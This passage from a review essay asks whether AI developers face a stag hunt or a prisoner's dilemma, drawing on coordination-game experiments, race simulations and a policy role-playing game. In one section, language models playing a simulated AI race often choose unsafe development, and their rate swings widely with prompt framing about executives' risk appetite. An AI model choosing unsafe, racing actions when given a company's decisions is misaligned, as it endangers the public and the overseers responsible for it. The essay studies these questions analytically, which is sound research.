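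However, hare also becomes safer down the table. In the first game it pays 42 or 12, so it is a gamble too, while in the last it pays 35 or 40, which is almost a guaranteed income. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* tested the two explanations separately. Far more people chose the risk-dominant option when hare became safer relative to stag and the cost of a wrong guess stayed the same. Raising only the cost of a wrong guess didn't change their choices.

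This is mildly encouraging for AI, because racing is also a sizable gamble. In the worked payoffs for two equal states at C = 2, where the required confidence is 79 percent, racing pays 0.45 if the other state restrains and 0.13 if it races, while restraint pays 0.50 and −0.06 in the same two cases. Real players might therefore choose restraint more often than they would if racing paid about the same either way.

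#### Required confidence as a predictor

The pooled data cover 970 participants and 18 combinations of payoffs. Dal Bó and colleagues found that people chose stag more often when the required confidence was lower, and that this relationship grew stronger with experience. But 13 of the 18 combinations had a required confidence between two thirds and 80 percent, so they ran a new experiment with a wider range.

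In the main version of the experiment, 70 students at Brown University saw 16 stag hunts on one screen and made a choice in each. They did this for 15 rounds and never had the same partner twice. One randomly selected game determined their pay, at $35 per 100 points. Hunting stag together always paid each player 90 points and hunting hare together always paid 60, while T and S varied.

The next table lists the eight games in which T is at least as large as P, as one would expect in an AI race. In the other eight, a hare hunter earned less if the partner hunted stag than if the partner also hunted hare.

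| Hare against stag (T) | Stag against hare (S) | Required confidence | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 30 | 0.86 | 51% | 21% |
| 85 | 20 | 0.89 | 39% | 11% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

First-round choices differed only moderately between games. By the last round, the share of players choosing stag had risen in the one game where the required confidence was below one half and fallen in all the others. This is roughly what the learning models predict, since players who start out hopeful and meet hare hunters lose confidence. The game with T = 85 and S = 40 departs from this prediction. Half the players still chose stag there, perhaps because they lost only 20 points by a mistake.

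Risk dominance predicted behavior poorly in other ways too. In one game with a required confidence of 0.47, only 40 percent of players chose stag in the last round, although stag was risk-dominant. In another game, with a required confidence of 0.43, the share choosing stag reached more than 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in a different session. Both sessions had the same payoffs, so the difference came from how their members happened to play, as we would expect in a game with two equilibria.

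When Dal Bó and colleagues gave new participants one game at a time, people chose stag more often. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, stag became more common with experience and reached high levels, even though the required confidence was 0.62. Adding options to complicate the single game didn't reverse this, so complexity doesn't seem to explain why people chose stag less when they saw several games together. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that the other games on the screen affected how people played each one. If so, restraint may be harder for AI companies to coordinate, because they compete for customers, staff and chips while they decide whether to hold back.

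People seem to choose hare because they doubt the other player, rather than because they dislike risk, and they respond to that doubt differently from how they respond to a coin toss. Some sessions paid participants in lottery tickets, a method designed to make them indifferent to risk, and these participants behaved almost exactly like the others.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found a similar pattern in 2018 by pooling experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas from 15 articles. Cooperation was rare when the required confidence was above one half, and became more common the further it fell below that level. Repetition therefore seems to help much less when it makes cooperation possible but not safe, as Spagnolo and Blonski had argued from theory.

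### Promises in a stag hunt and in a prisoner's dilemma

Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag is worthless if the speaker would want the other player to hunt stag even when planning to hunt hare. But Cooper and colleagues tested messages in a game where nobody gained by lying, because hunting hare earned 800 points whatever the partner did. Without messages, no pairs hunted stag together in the last 11 rounds. The share rose to 53 percent when one player in each pair could announce a choice, and to 90 percent when both could.

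Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton then changed the payoffs so that a player planning to hunt hare could gain by promising stag. In their game, a hare hunter earned 900 points if the partner hunted stag and 700 if not. Both players could send messages, and 81 percent of the messages promised stag, but players chose it only 42 percent of the time. Messages still helped, since only 19 percent chose stag without them. When both players had promised stag, only half kept their word, compared with 96 percent when the same researchers repeated Cooper and colleagues' game.

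Charness (2000) reached a more optimistic result in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. In the experiment, 252 people at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona played ten rounds with partners drawn at random from a group of six. One player in each pair marked a message on paper saying which option they intended to play. In the stag hunts, R was 90, T was 80 and P was 70. S was 50, 10 or 0, which gave required confidences of 67, 86 and 88 percent. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with T = 120, R = 90, P = 70 and S = 10.

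| Version | Messages promising to cooperate | Promises the sender kept | Pairs that both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Aumann's argument fails in the second row, where nearly all senders told the truth and nearly all of their partners believed them. Cooperation was about as common when it required 88 percent confidence that the partner would cooperate as when it required 67 percent. Charness also tested one-way messages with the payoffs that Clark and colleagues had used, and 84 percent of pairs hunted stag together. The poor result in Clark and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from its two-way messages, its use of computers or its participants.

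The prisoner's dilemma results rule out the simplest explanation, that people just dislike breaking a written promise. Most senders promised to cooperate there too, but about nine in ten broke the promise. Their partners expected this and rarely cooperated. The different payoffs made promises that were reliable in the other game nearly worthless in this one. The reliability of an AI developer's pledge of restraint might likewise depend on which game the developer is in, and its rivals may not know which game that is.

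The order of choosing and messaging also made a large difference. When senders had to choose an action before sending a message about it, two of the six groups hunted stag almost all the time, two settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Joseph Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection would be stronger in this case, because the sender has already decided what to do and can only be trying to influence the partner. On the strictest test, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no communication, although other tests suggested that messages helped a little. This version may be the more realistic one for AI companies, which have often settled a plan internally before announcing it.

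### Getting a stuck group to move

In the experiments so far, players mostly start with no history of playing together. An AI race already under way is closer to a group that has spent several rounds in the worse equilibrium and has learned to expect nothing better.

In an experiment published in 2006, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper tried to raise effort in such groups by paying them more to coordinate. As in the large-group game above, everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group. The bonus for coordinating started low, and most groups sank to low effort. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus, and effort rose. A large increase worked no better than a small one, and when they later cut the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

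The lasting effect is expected in a game with two equilibria. If AI developers are in a stag hunt, a temporary subsidy or penalty could therefore have permanent effects. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each developer would go back to racing as soon as the incentive ended.

Making the bad outcome visibly worse can also move a group to a better equilibrium. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer (1996) used a game in which pay depended on the group's median choice, and changed the payoffs partway through so that players could profit only by coordinating on a high median. According to Charness, groups moved to better equilibria when everyone knew that everyone faced the new payoffs, but the median didn't change when each player learned about them privately.

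The players knew the same things about their own payoffs in both cases, but only the shared knowledge gave them reason to expect that the others would aim high to avoid a certain loss. This directly supports the idea that a public warning can work where a private one fails, although the players stood to lose only a few dollars and had no reason to doubt the warning.

In a similar game, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play. Groups moved toward the best equilibrium when they had paid to play, but never when they played for free. Players can infer from a high price that the others expect a good outcome, since nobody would knowingly pay more than the game was worth. But the auction also selected the most optimistic bidders, so it is hard to tell how much the price itself contributed. Such an auction would be strange for AI, but requiring a sacrifice to join an agreement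 might work in the same way.

In experiments by Roberto Weber (2006), groups that began large coordinated poorly. Weber also started with small groups, which coordinate more easily, and slowly added newcomers who could see how the group had played so far. Some of these groups grew large without losing their high effort. A newcomer who sees a long record of cooperation needs less faith in the others than a founding member of a large group does. For AI, this favors an agreement that begins with two or three developers and admits others later, provided the first few are better off holding back while the rest still race.

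Inequality between players can also make coordination harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) in which six players had to raise enough money over ten rounds to avoid a loss. For the first three rounds, the software made three poor players give the maximum and three rich players give nothing. Once players chose their own contributions, the rich still gave much less than the poor. Groups that could also make nonbinding pledges in rounds 4 and 7 were much more likely to reach the target, because rich players offered to make up the difference and poor players believed them.

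### When a known danger changes the game

Apart from Charness's prisoner's dilemma, all the experiments described so far use games that are already stag hunts. None of them tests whether a shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The closest test is a series of climate change experiments that the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg began in 2012.

#### The design

Ten students at the University of Magdeburg each received €31. Each could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for a common pool, buying up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, although the instructions didn't mention the climate. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05, regardless of who had bought it.

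Without any catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns only 5, but it earns the group 50. If everyone buys all the cheap chips, each ends up with €35, compared with €31 if nobody buys any. Expensive chips aren't worth buying even for the group, because each costs €1 and earns the group only 50 cents.

Most versions included a catastrophe that cost every player €15 unless the pool reached a certain number of chips. If the players know that the threshold is 150, each can give ten cheap chips and five expensive ones and finish with €32.50. Giving one expensive chip fewer would save a player €1 and lose them €15.05, so nobody gains by doing it. But if the others give nothing, one player can't reach 150 alone, so giving nothing is the best reply.

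The payoffs are easy to compare with an AI race if players can only give 15 chips or none. Each player then gets R = 32.50 if all ten give, T = 22.75 for giving nothing while the other nine give, P = 16 if nobody gives, and S = 10.75 for giving alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. A player should give if there is at least a 35 percent chance that all nine others will, or about an 89 percent chance for each if they decide independently. In the actual game, a cautious player could also give a few extra chips to make up for someone else's shortfall.

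Uncertainty about the threshold can turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the required number of chips is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each chip within this range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the usual 5 cents. A player who buys an expensive chip therefore pays €1 and gets back 20 cents, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. If the range is only 145 to 155, an expensive chip within it reduces the chance by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than its €1 price.

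In general, a group can sustain full cooperation only if

loss from catastrophe ≥ (cost of an expensive chip − its direct return) × width of the range

With these numbers, 15 ≥ 0.95 × width, so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett had earlier described nature as enforcing an agreement when the net benefit of avoiding a threshold is high enough. A player who gives too little causes the catastrophe and also suffers from it, so nobody else has to punish them.

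Each version had ten groups of ten. After five practice rounds with changing groups, each participant proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount. The pledges weren't binding, but everyone saw them. Participants then played once for real money. If the threshold was uncertain, a computerized spinning wheel chose it at the end.

#### The results

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five kinds of threshold in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (2014), they compared two of these, which they had first used in 2012, with a version that had no catastrophe.

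| Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | Game | Groups that avoided it | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Prisoner's dilemma | – | 33% |
| 150 | Stag hunt | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Stag hunt | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Prisoner's dilemma | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Prisoner's dilemma | None | 46% |
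| 100 to 200 | Prisoner's dilemma | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Groups often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was 10 chips wide, but none did when it was 20. The expected threshold was 150 and the loss was €15 in every case, so neither can explain the change. The game-theoretic model correctly predicted that behavior would change between these two versions.

The danger still increased contributions somewhat after the game went back to a prisoner's dilemma. Groups gave an average of 49 chips when there was no possible catastrophe and 77 when the threshold for preventing one was somewhere between 100 and 200, so the average fell short of even the lowest possible threshold. With a known threshold, groups gave 151.

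The pledges support Charness's finding about promises. When players knew the threshold, 71 percent said they pledged mainly to signal what they intended to give or to build trust. With the widest range, only 24 percent said this, and 66 percent said they wanted to get others to give more. Players in that version pledged about 16 chips each, slightly more than players who knew the threshold, but then gave about 8, so the pledges alone would have wrongly suggested that they were the more cooperative group.

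These results support the central claim about AI, that a shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test the effect of a bigger loss. They varied how precisely players knew the threshold and kept the size of the loss fixed. In their formula, a bigger loss has the same effect as a narrower range of possible thresholds, and raising the loss from €15 to €95 would turn the game with the widest range into a stag hunt.

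A player's choice depends on how much its own restraint reduces the expected loss. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that holds back when its rival does removes a 12.3 percent chance of catastrophe, so its choice matters a great deal. With many developers and no agreement about where the danger begins, each could reasonably think that its own restraint hardly matters. The players who faced the range from 100 to 200 were in the same position.

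Some kinds of uncertainty harm coordination less than others. In their 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg also made players unsure how large the loss would be, and this didn't affect the players' behavior. By analogy, AI developers might not need to agree on exactly how bad a disaster would be if they agreed on which step would cause it.

#### Learning about the threshold midway

In these experiments, players know from the start how uncertain the threshold is, but real warnings tend to arrive late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the effect of late warnings in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia in groups of six. Each player began with $40 and gave $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their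 remaining money.

Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before round 6, two sets of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Players made proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6, and after each round they could see what everyone had given.

| What the group knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
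|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 in round 6 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 in round 6 | $124 | 70% |

The first two rows closely match the results of an earlier experiment with the same design, in which groups gave €121 and €101 on average. Players in that experiment did particularly badly when they didn't even know how likely each threshold was, a situation closer to that of AI developers.

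The precise warning worked fairly well. Groups that received it gave significantly more in the second half than groups that stayed uncertain. The difference in how many groups reached $120 wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each version, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Only 20 percent of the warned groups reached $132, which would have made them completely safe at $22 a player. The less precise warning made little difference.

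This partly answers the worry that evidence of danger may come too late to change behavior. But groups in all four versions had given similar amounts in the first five rounds, so people hadn't lost faith in each other when the warning came. A group whose cooperation had already collapsed might respond less.

### From students to companies and states

Laboratory players are strangers who may never meet again, while the leading AI developers are few and deal with one another for years. This difference should make restraint easier for developers. Small fixed groups coordinated well in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment. In the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues, among games with a required confidence of 80 percent, stag was more common in experiments where the same two people were likely to meet more often.

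Companies and governments also make decisions in teams. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) noted in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* that earlier research had concentrated on individuals, and they found that teams coordinated better than individuals. The teams were made up of students, but there is no obvious reason to expect a cabinet or a board to be worse at seeing the benefit of a better equilibrium.

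The size of the stakes is harder to allow for. Participants in the Brown University experiment took home about $34 on average, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player a reserve of €20 so nobody would leave out of pocket. People who can afford to lose may risk trusting others when they wouldn't if a company or a country were at stake. They might also ignore the threat of losing €15 but be terrified by the threat of a real catastrophe. The lottery-ticket sessions suggest that attitudes to risk don't matter much over a few dollars, but that is little evidence of how leaders would behave if they thought a wrong guess could destroy them.

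The most important difference from AI development is probably that participants knew which game they were playing. They read the same instructions, and in the climate experiments they had to answer test questions before they could play. AI developers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so one may think it is in a stag hunt while another thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The laboratory failures are therefore more worrying than the successes are reassuring, because students often ended up in the worse equilibrium even when nobody disputed the payoffs.

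Players in these experiments also couldn't hide their past choices. In the climate games, everyone saw exactly how much each person had given and was uncertain only about future contributions. An AI developer can see its rival's products but usually not its training runs, so it may not find out whether the rival kept a promise until the race is nearly over.

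## Experiments and simulations of AI races

Most of the experiments described so far used abstract games, but researchers have also put people, simulated developers and language models into games that represent an AI race. The most carefully controlled of these games leaves out the shared danger that the stag hunt account depends on.

### People racing for a prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment run between June 2024 and July 2025. The experiment's single-round payoffs are an example of deadlock, as described earlier. Of the 471 people who joined through the recruitment site Prolific, 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy" and earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

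In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round also paid up to 2.4 points, and unsafe development paid more than safe development whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

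A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a player who chose unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback. A player who lost got no prize but kept their points and faced no risk of a setback.

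After the first round, players chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent. The experimenters had predicted that people would choose it less often at 90 percent. Players' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either.

Players with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose unsafe more often (64 percent of the time), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But the experimenters added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

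The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe as after the rival had chosen safe. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs. For players who had just chosen safe themselves, the ratio was about 1.8 in the main analysis but only 1.3 in a regression that gave each pair its own baseline, and the lower estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

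The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant, and only in a regression that also included the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The experimenters found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so they need to be tested on new data.

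### Which game the players faced

If each player commits to one choice for the entire race, two safe players expect 59 points each, which is more than two unsafe players each expect when the maximum risk is above 13 percent.

Safety becomes a best reply to safety only when the risk of a setback passes 51.5 percent. A lone unsafe player doesn't have to share the prize, so its expected score is 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. Below 51.5 percent risk, that is more than the 59 points it would get if both players were safe. Mutual safety gives each player more points than mutual unsafe development once the risk passes 13 percent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma between 13 and 51.5 percent. Above 92 percent, safety is also the best reply to unsafe development.

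| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game if choices are fixed | Players chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

None of the three groups faced a prisoner's dilemma by this measure, and two faced a stag hunt. We calculate from these payoffs that, for safe to be the better choice, a player needed to be 68 percent confident that the rival would also choose safe when the maximum risk was 60 percent, but only 3 percent confident when it was 90 percent. If the players had seen the game this way, nearly everyone in the 90 percent group should have chosen safe.

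But real players could change course during the race, which makes a rival who always chooses safe easy to exploit. A player can choose unsafe once, move half a step ahead, and then choose safe until the end. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this player has a 10 percent chance of a setback and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players always choose safe.

The experimenters therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these included, all the equilibria at 10 and 60 percent involve racing. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and copy each other. Mutual racing is not an equilibrium there because a player does better by falling half a step behind, which forfeits the prize but avoids the risk. In this fuller version, none of the three groups faced a stag hunt,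 because restraint and racing were never both equilibria.

The fuller version doesn't fit the players' behavior well either. It predicts a sharp change between 60 and 90 percent, where the experiment found none. Many players may simply have wanted to win, or may not have worked out how much risk they were taking.

Racing in this experiment also endangered only the player who raced, and a rival who lost was completely safe. The experiment therefore can't show whether fear of a shared catastrophe leads people to hold back. Every participant also had a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

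### When developers copy success

The experiment grew out of a model in which developers learn by imitation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of 100 developers with three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. The model works as follows:

1. Two developers race for a prize B. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, while an unsafe one is s times as fast and needs only W/s.
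2. In each round they also share some market income in proportion to their speed, and safe developers pay a cost for their precautions.
3. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. Regulators may also catch unsafe developers, who then lose that round's income.
4. Developers compare their average earnings per round with those of others and tend to copy whoever earns more. Now and then, one tries a strategy at random.
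5. Over many repetitions, the population spends most of its time using the strategies that spread most easily.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income from each round. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, while an unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes all of it. The payoffs in the next table follow from the paper's formulas, leaving out the income from each round, with B/W set to 1 and unsafe developers assumed to be 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

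| Chance of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game | Which behavior spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe |

Developers are jointly better off acting safely when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent here. But safe behavior spreads only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between these figures the dilemma zone, because developers there end up acting unsafely although all would earn more by acting safely.

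The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67 percent and a stag hunt from 67 to 78 percent. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, but racing is risk-dominant, so imitation favors racing, as it did in the earlier learning models. A regulator would have to change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but could succeed in the stag hunt by changing what developers expect of each other.

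Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. By the time a conditionally safe developer sees its rival cut corners, it has fallen too far behind to win by matching the rival's speed. More competitors make the problem worse, since one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five developers, the dilemma zone extends from 33 to 94 percent.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and conditional safety works much better. With the paper's standard payoffs and no monitoring, it outperforms constant unsafe play once p exceeds 25 percent, although developers would jointly earn more by taking risks until p reaches 50 percent. Han and colleagues concluded that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this range. The advice depends on counting only the developers' earnings, not harm to the public, and on assuming that a setback hurts only the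 developer that suffers it. If a setback also destroys the rival's earnings, conditional safety prevails only above 50 percent, and there is no gap between the two thresholds.

Sharing the setback has almost no effect on the short race because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose in a disaster. This limits what can be learned from the model about catastrophes. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a disaster can be far worse than losing the race, and restraint becomes a best reply once the disaster is bad enough.

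Learning by imitation is also an odd description of a race to build AGI, which may happen only once. Developers in the model have no beliefs about their rivals and can't plan ahead. The human experiment provides a rough test of this approach. With strong imitation, the version of the model fitted to that experiment predicts unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent for the three levels of risk (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). The experimenters could match the observed rates only by making imitation so weak that a player would copy someone earning 50 points more just 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The fit therefore provides little evidence about whether people learn this way.

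### Punishments, rewards and pledges

The same research group then looked for ways to shrink the dilemma zone in short races. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added safe developers that slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, but also slow themselves down. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both developers, safe development spreads throughout the dilemma zone.

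Punishment can also do harm in this model. When the chance of a setback is low, developers are jointly better off moving fast, and effective punishment stops them. A regulator would therefore need to know how dangerous the technology was before deciding whether to punish. Rewards, such as sharing staff or knowledge with safe developers, avoid this problem in the model.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposed pledges as another solution. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that refuses may race without punishment, but if a developer accepts and then races, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. Some developers in the model sign only to exploit others, as Aumann's argument about promises would lead us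 to expect.

The payoffs in the last table show why this can work. Developers willing to sign the pledge race against anyone who doesn't, so a developer that refuses gets P instead of T. At a 60 percent chance of a setback, P is 0.30 and mutual safety yields 0.50, so signing is better. Breaking the pledge would still yield 0.60, so the punishment is needed to deter it. At 20 percent, mutual racing yields more than mutual safety, so developers refuse to sign and keep racing. In the simulations, pledges improved safety in the dilemma zone without suppressing low-risk development.

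Both proposals assume that a developer can see whether its rival was unsafe in the last round, and that someone can slow the rival down before it wins. These conditions are the hardest parts of a real agreement, and the models can't show whether they are achievable. The pledge also leaves developers to judge the risk themselves, and if they underestimate it, they will refuse to sign when signing matters most.

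### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the race from the human experiment, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

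The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose the unsafe option every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 72 percent of the time at 60 percent and 54 percent of the time at 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every risk level. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose it at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People varied much more than copies of any one model, so even GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was close to the human average, didn't reproduce the range of human behavior.

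Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven main models, so it is unclear whether those models understood the race.

Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk instead of avoiding it raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the seven models given this test. In people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no effect. Anyone using these simulations to predict how AI companies will behave could get nearly any answer by describing the executives differently. The simulations are more useful as evidence of how AI systems might act if companies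 let them make such decisions, but the results apply only to the particular models and instructions tested.

### Playing companies and governments

Policy exercises can include features that the simpler games omit, such as espionage, elections and treaties. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise first developed in 2018, four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training for such work.

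In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their moves secret. Each team has its own conditions for victory, but in some outcomes everyone loses. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but no team ever delayed because of an immediate safety concern. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.

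Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology together. The facilitator could then ask each team in private whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. A good outcome was most likely when teams recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification.

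These findings are suggestive, but the evidence is thin. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper gives few counts, so claims that something "usually" happened are hard to check. An average game took less than five hours, which left little time for a betrayed team to retaliate or for trust to recover. Players also knew that no real catastrophe would follow, although many were already worried about AI risk.

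The exercise also doesn't show which game the teams thought they were in. A team that broke an agreement may have wanted to exploit the others' restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or may have feared the others would cheat first, as in a stag hunt. Facilitators could help separate these motives by asking each team, before it decides whether to comply, how likely it thinks the others are to comply and what it would do if it were certain they would.

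## Do AI developers face a stag hunt? Estimates and disagreements

Whether AI developers face a stag hunt depends mainly on whether R exceeds T, meaning that a developer would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Nobody can observe these payoffs directly, so researchers infer them from assumptions about what winning would bring and how dangerous racing would be. Most researchers have states in mind, usually the United States and China, and companies may face a different game.

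### Why researchers disagree about the game

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and argue that both are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. The second is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. A state that races would then face three dangers in succession:

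- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is complete. If spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has even more reason to attack.
- An advantage over every other military requires capabilities to grow extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system.
- Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country, so an American victory could end American democracy.

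Each of these dangers lowers T. In the worked example from Roussel and colleagues' model, racing against a paused rival is worth 0.57 at C = 1, compared with 0.50 for mutual restraint. If racing alone also brings a 10 percent chance of a war as harmful as an uncontrolled AI, it is worth only 0.41. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, although the AI itself is no more dangerous.

Even if the game is a stag hunt, restraint may be easy or very hard to achieve. Katzke and Futerman's payoff table seems to have two entries reversed, since as printed it makes restraint the better choice even against a racing rival. With those entries swapped, R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and a state needs to be only 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of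 its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage. They developed their case further with Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). One reason for doubt is the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missile launchers even from a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to eliminate any lead.

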